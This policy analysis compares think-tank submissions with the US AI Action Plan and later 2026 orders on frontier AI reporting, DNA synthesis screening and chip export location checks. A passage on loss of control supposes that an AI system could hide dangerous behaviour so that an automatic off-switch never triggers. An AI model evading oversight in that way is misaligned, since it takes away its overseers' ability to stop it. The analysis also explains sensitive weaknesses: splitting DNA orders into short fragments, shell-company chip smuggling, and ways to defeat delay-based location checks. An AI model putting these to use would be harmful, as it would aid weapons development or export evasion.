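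The Center for AI Policy wanted the government to recognize frontier AI as essential infrastructure, as a way to gather data on cyber incidents. Its *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in January before the request for comment, described one way to do this, in which the cybersecurity agency CISA would extend the existing incident-reporting regime for critical infrastructure to AI companies. The January plan also proposed requiring companies to write minimum safety plans and share them with the government, ideally with outside parties checking that they kept to them. The March submission asked the government to insist that frontier developers take part in emergency planning.

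Protecting whistleblowers had more support. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to protect employees who report dangerous activities through proper channels, even if the activity is not clearly illegal. Few laws deal with frontier AI, so an employee could report something alarming that breaks none of them. The group modelled its proposal on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programme for confidential allegations. The Future of Life Institute wanted whistleblowers to have anonymity, protection from retaliation and incentives to come forward. Its proposal covered reports of lost control over AI, negligence and "engineered social agendas", a phrase from Trump's executive order.

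Almost none of the think tanks pressed for liability. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a general rule making developers pay for the harm their models cause. The Future of Life Institute came closest, asking that Congress let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) penalize companies whose AI is capable of superhuman persuasion, though it ultimately wanted such systems banned. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted to shield researchers from liability when they look for flaws in good faith. One likely reason so few pressed for liability is that an action plan gives instructions to agencies, while liability is mostly a matter for legislatures and courts.

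The Future of Life Institute made the most radical requests on loss of control. It wanted a moratorium on developing systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. It also wanted every advanced system to have a compulsory off-switch that would halt it automatically when it behaved dangerously and leave a human to decide whether to restart it. The most capable systems would have a dead-man's switch, which shuts a machine down unless someone keeps signalling that it may run.

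An off-switch triggered by dangerous behaviour works only if something detects that behaviour, and a system that could hide its behaviour might never trigger it. A dead-man's switch doesn't depend on an automatic detector, but the person sending the signal still has to notice that something is wrong. The moratorium would have needed a test to identify systems that might escape control, and the institute did not supply one.

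The institute presented all this as a way to keep the presidency from losing power to an AI or a rival authority. Jason Van Beek, who wrote the submission, had advised John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, for 20 years and evidently wrote with a Republican White House in mind.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring federal contractors that build state-of-the-art models to demonstrate robust safeguards against helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. This would not require a new regulator, but a developer could avoid the duty by giving up its federal business.

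### Where FAI and the safety groups agreed

FAI and most of these groups agreed that the government should know what frontier developers are building. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund requested stronger reporting requirements, close to what FAI wanted from section 4.2, according to its announcement *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. The Future of Life Institute suggested an office in the National Security Council to follow developments, and procedures for alerts and emergencies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a council of experts that the White House could convene quickly when a new threat appeared. Either the office or the council would have done part of the Operations Center's job, though the council would have met only when needed.

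Contrary to their reputations, FAI was tougher on reporting than Americans for Responsible Innovation. It disagreed with the safety groups about limiting what companies may build. FAI wanted AI development free of unnecessary regulation, and thought the spread of powerful capabilities was probably unavoidable. On that view, the government needs early warning, and a moratorium would at best delay the problem.

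### What the plan offered instead

The plan did not require developers to report, admit auditors or install safeguards. The closest passages in the text that AGORA reproduces are about sharing information on threats and responding to incidents.

| Request | The plan's wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bring back compulsory disclosures under section 4.2 | Nothing | Absent |
| Demand information under the Defense Production Act | Nothing | Absent |
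| Require third-party security audits | Nothing | Absent |
| Require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | "Encourage the responsible sharing" of information on vulnerabilities | Weakened |
| Set up a voluntary channel for dangerous AI behaviour | Sharing of AI security threats and vulnerabilities only | Weakened |
| Share threat information with AI developers | "Establish" a sharing centre for critical infrastructure | Weakened |
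| Protect whistleblowers at AI companies | Nothing | Absent |
| Make safeguards against weapons a condition of contracts | Nothing | Absent |
| Require off-switches and a moratorium on uncontrollable systems | Nothing | Absent |

On a stricter reading, the first of these could be classed as contrary to the plan, which lists the revocation of Biden's order among the president's achievements. The plan comes close to the request about contracts because it uses federal purchasing to influence developers, but it requires their language models to be "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

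The plan diverged from the safety groups on liability. It recommended reviewing FTC investigations begun under Biden to ensure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommended seeking changes to any past FTC orders that unduly burdened innovation.

The main new institution was to be an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from CAISI and the national cyber director's office. Organizations use ISACs to warn one another about cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive noted that this would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector. If a power company found that attackers had corrupted its AI system's training data, for instance, it could tell the AI-ISAC, which would warn hospitals and banks that use similar systems.

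The plan paired the centre with a set of instructions to agencies:

- Homeland Security is to publish guidance for companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats.
- Federal agencies are to pass on vulnerabilities they know about.
- NIST is to work with industry so that incident response teams have standards and equipment for AI failures.
- CISA is to revise its response playbooks so that an agency's security chief consults its AI chief during an incident.

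These measures are useful, and in one way they do more than section 4.2 did, because a warning from the centre might help a hospital under attack, whereas a confidential report to the Commerce Department would not.

But the centre can't replace compulsory disclosure, because it is meant for organizations that run critical infrastructure. They can describe attacks they have seen, but they don't know what a developer is training, how well it guards the weights or what its own tests found. Most of the information that section 4.2 covered exists before a model reaches any customer. The plan also didn't require anyone to report to the centre, so a company that feared embarrassment could keep quiet.

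### The case for leaving duties out

The plan argued that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group opposed to restrictions on AI, argued for the same conclusion on economic and security grounds. Its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) called for "permissionless" development, in which companies don't need approval to build.

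A more technical version of the early-stage argument is that mandatory audits may be expensive and certify very little if auditors have no agreed standard to apply. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described the science of AI security and safety as "still nascent", with many open questions about how to test advanced models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had no products to protect, also thought evaluation science was in its infancy.

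This is a good objection to the Center for AI Policy's audits, at least as of early 2025, but a much weaker one to FAI's proposal. A company doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to report that it is training a large model, who has access to the weights, and what its tests found. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI is also has more reason to collect this information.

Cost is also a stronger argument against some duties than others. Section 4.2 applied only to the few companies able to pay for enormous training runs, and they already had most of the information on file. Requiring every company that uses AI to report every security incident would cost far more. Reporting also creates a security risk, because a government office that holds the secrets of every leading developer is an attractive target for spies.

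Voluntary sharing is least reliable with companies that have something to hide or never signed an agreement, and those are the companies where it matters most. Opponents could also point to the access that Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving AISI, but both companies had signed agreements.

### How the safety groups reacted

The safety groups had asked for much more than they got, but their first reactions were fairly positive. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* collected several of them the week the plan was published. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it.

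Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute was more critical. He saw some steps in the right direction but considered the plan "at best a start" and a missed opportunity to discuss loss of control explicitly. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, wrote that an evaluations ecosystem helps only if companies evaluate their models, which they were not required to do.

Low expectations explain some of this warmth. Transformer described them as "rock bottom" before the release, after months of rhetoric in favour of building AI as fast as possible. But some of the praise was for specific provisions. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Researchers React*, a staff member welcomed the AI-ISAC and the Homeland Security guidance as parts of the "nervous system" for AI threats that the group had previously recommended. The Institute for Law & AI approved of the attention to interpretability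 and the emphasis on standards. The groups' later proposals suggest that they still favoured duties on developers.

### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, again took up what the government should learn about a frontier model before its release. It set up classified tests and an access period of up to 30 days, and CAISI's role in voluntary testing now has to fit around both. The text in the Federal Register shows which of the 2025 ideas the order kept.

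The order includes FAI's capability test. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" based on its performance in classified tests, with no compute threshold. But the tests measure only cyber capabilities, and a developer whose model qualifies has no duty to disclose anything. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Section 4.2 of Biden's 2023 AI order had not required any of those either, so the clause does not rule out compulsory reporting.

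The order also set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury. Companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. The clearinghouse resembles the plan's information-sharing centre but puts more emphasis on repairs. The order has no provision for whistleblowers, outside audits, off-switches or compulsory incident reports.

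The administration may have considered going further. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that an earlier draft, scrapped in May, had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the draft the White House postponed in late May as nearly identical to the final order. Both accounts could be right if several drafts were circulating, but the discrepancy makes it unsafe to say that the White House came close to imposing a duty.

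The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. It warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy objected in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* that the order does not explain which factors will determine the threshold, and that future models may be dangerous in fields other than hacking.

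The briefing also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government was willing to compel a developer in a particular case while keeping its general policy voluntary, which is arguably less predictable for companies than a published rule. Secrecy makes the policy even harder to predict. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology led a coalition letter about the public release of the White House framework. Signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

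### Proposals for legislation

Congress could impose the duties that the administration avoided. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service pointed to two measures as examples. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would make developers evaluate certain models before deployment. It approaches testing as a civil rights issue, which FAI had asked the administration to keep separate from catastrophic risk. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. This draft is closer to the 2025 submissions because it combines the kind of disclosure FAI wanted with the kind of outside scrutiny the Center for AI Policy wanted.

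The safety groups' own requests had become more demanding by then. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which had asked for voluntary incident reports in March 2025, published a blueprint for federal safety standards in August 2026. The government would independently check that developers met the standards. Developers would also regularly give officials confidential information about how far AI is automating AI research, a subject close to the self-improving systems that the Future of Life Institute had wanted to halt. These duties would fall on a handful of well-resourced companies. In return, a company that met the federal standards would also satisfy any equivalent or less demanding state requirements.

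The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

The framework relied on private assessors, like the audits the Center for AI Policy proposed. The institute noted that this industry would have to be built from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers to cover, government assessors might be faster and more independent. It also regarded liability for severe harms as the framework's backstop and the hardest part to define.

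## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Screening puts duties mainly on the companies that make DNA, whereas audits and incident reports would have put them on AI developers. Someone who gets a virus design from an AI model still needs physical material to build the virus, and a supplier can refuse to sell that material. The plan gave biosecurity groups much of what they wanted on screening, but Trump had already ordered most of that in May 2025, and the new rules did not appear until November 2026.

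### How people buy synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can order it online from a company that makes DNA to a specified sequence. Laboratories can join these pieces into longer genes, or even into the complete genome of a virus or bacterium. They can also buy a benchtop synthesizer and make DNA themselves. The term "nucleic acid synthesis" covers RNA as well as DNA.

Screening combines two checks. Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The DNA seller also verifies who the customer is and checks whether they have a legitimate reason to buy. The sequence check is not enough by itself, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

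*Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's submission, describes how a Guardian journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier in 2006. The fragment could not have produced a virus, but the purchase exposed gaps in screening. Synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to run voluntary safeguards, but other companies had no obligation to do the same.

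A buyer turned away by one company can try another, which may never learn of the refusal because companies don't see each other's orders. A buyer can also divide a dangerous sequence into fragments, order each from a different company and join them afterwards. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, pointed out that suppliers can't tell whether a fragment would combine with other orders into something dangerous.

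### The 2024 framework

Government guidance on screening goes back to 2010, when it was a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released in April 2024 under Biden's executive order on AI, required anyone with federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from suppliers that followed the framework. Those suppliers were to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and maintain cybersecurity.

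However, a supplier qualified just by attesting that it did these things. It could do so in good faith and still miss dangerous sequences because its software was poor. Stricter rules were due in October 2026. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which ran an information site about the framework, suppliers would have to try to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even those that did not come from a regulated pathogen or toxin. Manufacturers would have to build screening into benchtop machines.

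Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, three months before funded researchers had to comply with its framework for screening synthetic DNA purchases. Hopkins and colleagues, whose centre kept a list of suppliers that had attested to following the framework, received many questions about whether it still applied. They expected that fewer suppliers were attesting as a result.

### What the May 2025 order had already changed

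Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", on 5 May 2025. The order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, as confirmed by a notice on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. In the biosecurity guide, Hopkins gave 1 August as the expected date for the new version and noted that the order renewed the condition on federal funding and added enforcement.

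In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Weathers (2025) pointed out that the order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days on settings that receive no federal funds.

It was unclear which rules applied in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the funding requirements as "countermanded" by the May order, while the Wilson Center treated the 2024 framework as still in force in August 2026. The official notice announces a replacement but contains no instructions for the interim.

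### Who asked for stronger screening

Four organizations asked for synthesis screening, but the think tanks closest to the administration did not. The submission from IFP (2025) does not mention it. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted tests of whether AI models could help with biological weapons, but its recommendations on frontier AI security do not cover DNA suppliers.

The Johns Hopkins centre wanted the administration to "preserve and reaffirm" the framework. It suggested extending the April deadline by a couple of months and asking users what guidance would help them. It feared that without clear direction from the White House, agencies might never add the stricter 2026 requirements to their funding terms. The centre described the self-attestation system but did not propose replacing it.

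*Public Comment*, Carter and Teran's submission for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, asked OSTP to strengthen the framework and commit to updating it every two years. It also called for the United States to lead international efforts on screening, partly so that American suppliers would not have to compete with less careful foreign ones.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed customer checks that vary with risk, as banks' checks do. For example, an unknown buyer ordering part of a toxin gene would face many more questions than a university laboratory ordering a harmless gene. The group also wanted the health department to update its database of dangerous sequences regularly, in consultation with AISI, as AI revealed new vulnerabilities.

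The most technical requests came from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit public-private partnership. EBRC (2025) wanted a federal agency or outside partner to support suppliers' screening, for example by verifying how well it works. It was particularly worried about AI-generated sequences, because software that looks for resemblance to known pathogens could miss a sequence that AI has disguised or designed from scratch. EBRC therefore asked that NIST study the problem and support standards for detecting, labelling and tracing such sequences.

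EBRC also proposed a partnership, modelled on cybersecurity's ISACs, through which biotechnology organizations could share warnings and voluntarily report data.

None of the four submissions called for screening to cover buyers without federal funds. The federal screening framework itself was in doubt in March 2025, so keeping it probably seemed more urgent.

The Johns Hopkins centre also made a commercial argument, observing that the American companies that led on screening were also market leaders. This is weak evidence that screening helps a business, since large companies can more easily afford it. The government was later less optimistic, noting in the preamble to its 2026 policy that responsible companies have had to compete against others that skip safeguards.

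### Biological AI models and data

The biosecurity groups also made requests about AI models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Hopkins said these models might help someone design a new pathogen that spreads more easily or evades existing treatments, whereas chatbots might help more people make a known pathogen, for which medicines may exist.

The Johns Hopkins centre wanted guidance extending the government's policy on dangerous pathogen research to work done entirely on computers. NTI asked for research into guardrails for both biological models and AI agents that work in laboratories with advanced robotics. EBRC wanted AISI to define the point at which a biological design tool becomes dangerous.

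The Johns Hopkins centre and EBRC both wanted more federal investment in high-quality biological data, which is scarce. But the same data can serve medicine and weapons, so the Johns Hopkins centre and its colleagues warned the government to weigh public access against the danger that some datasets could help people design pathogens or make them more virulent.

The plan's instructions on data mostly concern supply. A federal subcommittee is to recommend minimum quality standards for the biological data used in AI training, and agencies are to explore sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands. The plan also calls for secure computing environments for restricted federal data but does not single out data on pathogens. Hopkins's guide urged the government to exclude potential pandemic pathogens from the sequencing programme, or at least to secure the data.

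The guide called Evo 2, released in February 2025, the largest biological model at the time. Its training took 2.25 × 10^24 operations, more than twenty times the threshold above which Biden's AI order would have required companies to report such a model.

### What the plan adopted

Apart from testing models, the plan's biosecurity section has two actions, both on DNA suppliers. AGORA reproduces their wording.

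| Request | The plan's wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the screening condition on federal research money | "Require all institutions receiving Federal funding for scientific research" to use suppliers that screen | Adopted |
| Verify how well suppliers screen | "Create enforcement mechanisms"; no tests of suppliers | Weakened |
| Set up a partnership to share security information | "Facilitate data sharing" between DNA suppliers only | Weakened |
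| Match customer checks to the level of risk | "Customer verification procedures"; no tiers | Weakened |
| Update the list of dangerous sequences regularly | Nothing | Absent |
| Update the framework every two years | Nothing | Absent |
| Develop standards for AI-generated sequences | Nothing | Absent |
| Lead international efforts on screening | "Work with allies and partners" once the system matures | Weakened |
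| Research guardrails for biological AI models | Nothing specific to biology | Absent |
| Extend research oversight to work done on computers | Nothing | Absent |
| Invest in biological data | "Explore" a sequencing programme | Weakened |
| Weigh the risks of publishing dangerous biological data | Nothing specific to pathogens | Absent |

The grade for verification is debatable. The plan rejects "voluntary attestation", which goes further than most submitters asked. But EBRC was concerned about whether suppliers' screening software works, and penalizing universities that buy from disallowed suppliers doesn't test that.

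Data sharing was the plan's most original contribution. It calls for OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data to identify fraudulent or malicious customers. EBRC proposed a broader but vaguer partnership. Hopkins described one way to share data, in which NIST would designate a third party to run a database of suspicious orders. Suppliers would submit reports but could not look up each other's customers. The operator could check whether odd fragments reported by different suppliers fitted together. Hopkins thought Congress would probably have to pay for the database.

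Transformer reported that the biosecurity section "caught a lot of people by surprise", although the funding condition and its enforcement were already in the order Trump had signed in May, eleven weeks earlier. The plan's wording was slightly broader than the 2024 framework's, because it refers to all scientific research and not only the life sciences. The plan left out private buyers, whereas the May order had called for legislation to cover them.

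### The policy of November 2026

The August 2025 deadline passed without a new framework. That October, in response to a request for comment on rules that hold back AI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) urged the government to release the framework. When the Wilson Center checked in August 2026, it still found no replacement with enforcement mechanisms and no system for sharing customer data, though it acknowledged that some of the work might not be public.

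The White House issued the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* said the policy was 15 months late but did not explain why. The policy requires NIST to write standards and test software, which is far more work than updating an attestation form. Agreeing on that work may have caused the delay, though this is only a guess.

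The policy replaces attestation with certification. A university laboratory with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from a certified "Adherent Supplier". The supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that NIST has verified, verify the customer, and keep records for at least eight years. The software's operator reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concerns it cannot resolve.

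Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get past their screening. These requirements go further than the plan and include the verification EBRC wanted.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

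Experts welcomed the policy but found gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and assemble them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use, but doesn't require them to.

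Esvelt's objection is a reason for data sharing. The new reports to the FBI could expose a customer flagged by several screeners, but no one files a report if each fragment looks harmless by itself. Suppliers' records would help investigators trace the fragments, though probably after the attacker had received them. Neither NTI nor 王 describes a system for suppliers to compare orders, so there is still no public sign that OSTP has carried out this part of the plan.

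Money is another weakness, because NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted that the agency would get enough for so much work in so little time. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, reaching full force in October 2027. The government must review it at least every four years, whereas Carter and Teran had proposed a review every two years in NTI's submission.

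### Buyers without federal funds

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a large gap, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to pay for DNA with a federal grant. The policy can affect that person's order only if suppliers apply the same checks to all customers. NTI expected that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers might do so, but saw little reason for suppliers with only private customers to bear the cost.

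Certification could help an attacker choose where to buy. Funded researchers need a list of qualifying suppliers, and that list also shows which suppliers are missing. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post by the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, sets "strategic ambiguity" as a goal for 2030, meaning that bad actors should not easily be able to identify a lax supplier. Its other targets include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. Universal screening would remove the conflict between informing researchers and hiding lax suppliers, because no legal supplier would skip screening.

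In June 2026, IFP published Sentinel Bio's strategy for DNA security on its website, and FAI helped organize an open letter calling on Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The letter went well beyond what the four biosecurity submissions had requested. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists signatories including IFP's chief executive, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and executives of DNA manufacturers such as Twist Bioscience. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the AI Action Plan, also signed.

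The signatories accepted that the evidence on how much AI adds to biological risk today is "genuinely mixed". They based their case on the low cost of screening and on how fast AI is improving. They also argued that keeping order records deters misuse, because investigators could trace a threat to its source even if no single sequence had looked suspicious.

Gronvall's objection was more basic. She pointed out that people can modify existing DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. She regarded screening as necessary but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. She also noted that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, was more hopeful about the policy's reach abroad, since foreign suppliers that want American customers may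 have to adopt American standards. That incentive is weaker while the standards cover only federally funded purchases.

Two bipartisan bills are before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, and NIST would test screening software against AI-designed sequences as well as known ones. NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. If the current bills have not passed by then, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

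## Location checks on exported AI chips

AI chip exports are hard to control because the first sale is often legal. A firm in Malaysia, for example, can buy advanced American chips legally and then send them to China, despite US restrictions since October 2022 on selling the best chips there. Several submissions asked the government to find a way to check where chips are after they are sold. The plan recommended only that the government "explore" the idea.

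### How chips reach China

Smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a country that can import the chips legally. They relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), who described this route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

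An investigation and a criminal case cast doubt on Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer cited a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. The total amount diverted is unknown, which CNAS (2025) blamed partly on a lack of resources at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls.

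The Institute for Progress described how smugglers could exploit an exception to the export rules called Low Processing Performance. The exception let a company in most countries receive up to 1,700 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a powerful data centre chip, without a licence. There was no limit for the country as a whole, so smugglers could set up 60 shell companies and order 1,700 chips through each, for a total of 102,000. That was about as many as in the largest data centres then under construction.

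In this hypothetical example, even an understaffed BIS might have been suspicious of sixty new companies all ordering the maximum, but nothing in the exception would have blocked the orders.

### How a delay check works

GPS is unsuitable for tracking these chips. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* pointed out, its signals often can't get through data centre walls, and smugglers could fake them. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. The method relies on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip, which lets the chip prove its identity:

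1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signed challenge containing a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip checks that the challenge is genuine, signs the number with its own key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The result is the greatest possible distance to the chip.
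5. Other landmarks repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. In optical fibre it travels about 200 km per millisecond, according to *geoAR* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards. Suppose a verifier uses a landmark in Singapore to test whether a chip that should be in a local data centre could be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away.

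| Round trip | Greatest distance in a vacuum | Greatest distance in fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 22 ms | 3,300 km | 2,200 km | Only if the signal travelled faster than in fibre |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | Yes |

A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds even in a vacuum, so a 10-millisecond reply rules the city out. A verifier who assumes the signal travelled through fibre would also rule it out after the 22-millisecond reply, but a smuggler there might reply that quickly over a radio link, which carries signals at nearly the vacuum speed. Assuming the vacuum speed is safer but enlarges the circle of possible locations. Cables also bend and network equipment adds delay, so landmarks need to be fairly close to the chips.

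*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a related method on rented chips. The method located one chip to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and another to within 298 km where the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. Both results are precise enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen.

### What a delay check cannot show

A fast reply shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is inconclusive. The same paper noted that whoever controls the machine can add delay, block the test or cut the power. A smuggled chip would probably stop responding. Investigators would then have a reason to visit the buyer, but would not know where the chip had gone.

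The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If smugglers extracted it, they could use a device in Singapore to answer location checks in place of a chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel proposed identifying chips by tiny physical differences in their hardware instead. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

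Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip, so a chip used remotely from another country would still pass. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that Chinese firms also rent computing power this way from data centres in third countries.

### What the submissions requested

FAI asked for a feasibility study of delay-based verification and a central BIS registry of exported chips. The registry would make the location check much more useful by recording each chip's buyer and intended location. If a batch of chips stopped responding, BIS could look up the buyer and see whether chips from the same distributor had gone missing before.

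FAI also suggested pilots in countries suspected of helping smugglers, such as Singapore and Malaysia. Exporters would have to use location verification to sell chips there under the Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that restricted large chip sales to most countries. FAI did not want any such requirement for chips sold to users in the United States. This exemption would spare American companies the burden, but a smuggler could buy unmonitored chips in the United States and export them illegally.

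The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) made almost the same request, except that NIST would commission the study. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had set out the idea the year before and recommended combining delay checks with a chip registry. In its submission, IAPS argued that these tools could let companies export to riskier destinations, such as the Middle East, with less danger of the chips ending up in China.

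IFP based a general policy on this trade-off. It argued that blanket bans hurt American firms and encourage foreign competitors, but do nothing about chips already smuggled. Under its "conditional export controls", the government would tighten the rules in response to problems such as large-scale smuggling, but exempt chips with features that hinder smuggling or misuse. This would give chip makers a commercial reason to add those features.

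IFP proposed starting with the export exception used in its smuggling example. BIS would list suspected smuggling hotspots and sharply lower the number of ordinary chips that a company there could import under that exception. The company could still import up to 1,700 chips if those above the lower limit had geolocation or a similar feature. IFP did not propose a figure for the lower limit, but if it were 100, the 60 shell companies in the example could import only 6,000 ordinary chips in total instead of 102,000.

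*Conditional export controls on AI chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, sets out a fuller version. Existing controls would stay in place for all chips, and chips without a "High Security" certification would also face stricter ones.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund) went further than FAI or IFP, asking for mandatory location verification on advanced chips and a licensing and notification system. The summary of CNAS's submission, *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), asked for better export controls to keep leading chips from adversaries but did not mention location checks.

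### What the plan adopted

The plan, as reproduced by AGORA, lists two actions to enforce chip export controls. The Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council are to explore location verification with industry, using "new and existing" features of the chips. The Commerce Department is also to work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers are diverting chips.

| Request | The plan's wording | Grade |
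|---|---|---|
| Study the feasibility of location verification | "Explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" | Adopted |
| Make location verification mandatory | "Explore" | Weakened |
| Run pilots in countries suspected of diversion | "Explore"; no pilots or named countries | Weakened |
| Create a central registry of exported chips | Nothing | Absent |
| Exempt American buyers | Nothing | Absent |
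| Lower the limit on ordinary chips for smuggling hotspots | Nothing | Absent |
| Allow more exports of chips with location features | Nothing | Absent |
| Share intelligence on smuggling with BIS | "Collaborate with IC officials" | Adopted |
| Expand regional inspections | Information "could" be used to expand end-use monitoring | Weakened |
| Certify distributors that use approved shippers | Nothing | Absent |

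FAI and IAPS asked for a feasibility study, and the plan's commitment to "explore" location checks fairly matches that request. It is much weaker than the requirement the CAIS Action Fund wanted. The plan contains no exemption for American buyers, but they don't need one because it doesn't require anyone to use location checks.

End-use monitoring means checking that the buyer named on the paperwork has the chips and uses them as promised. The plan calls for more of it in countries with a high risk of diversion, especially those without a BIS export control officer. But it does not set a number of inspections or provide more inspectors, and funding for enforcement is a separate question.

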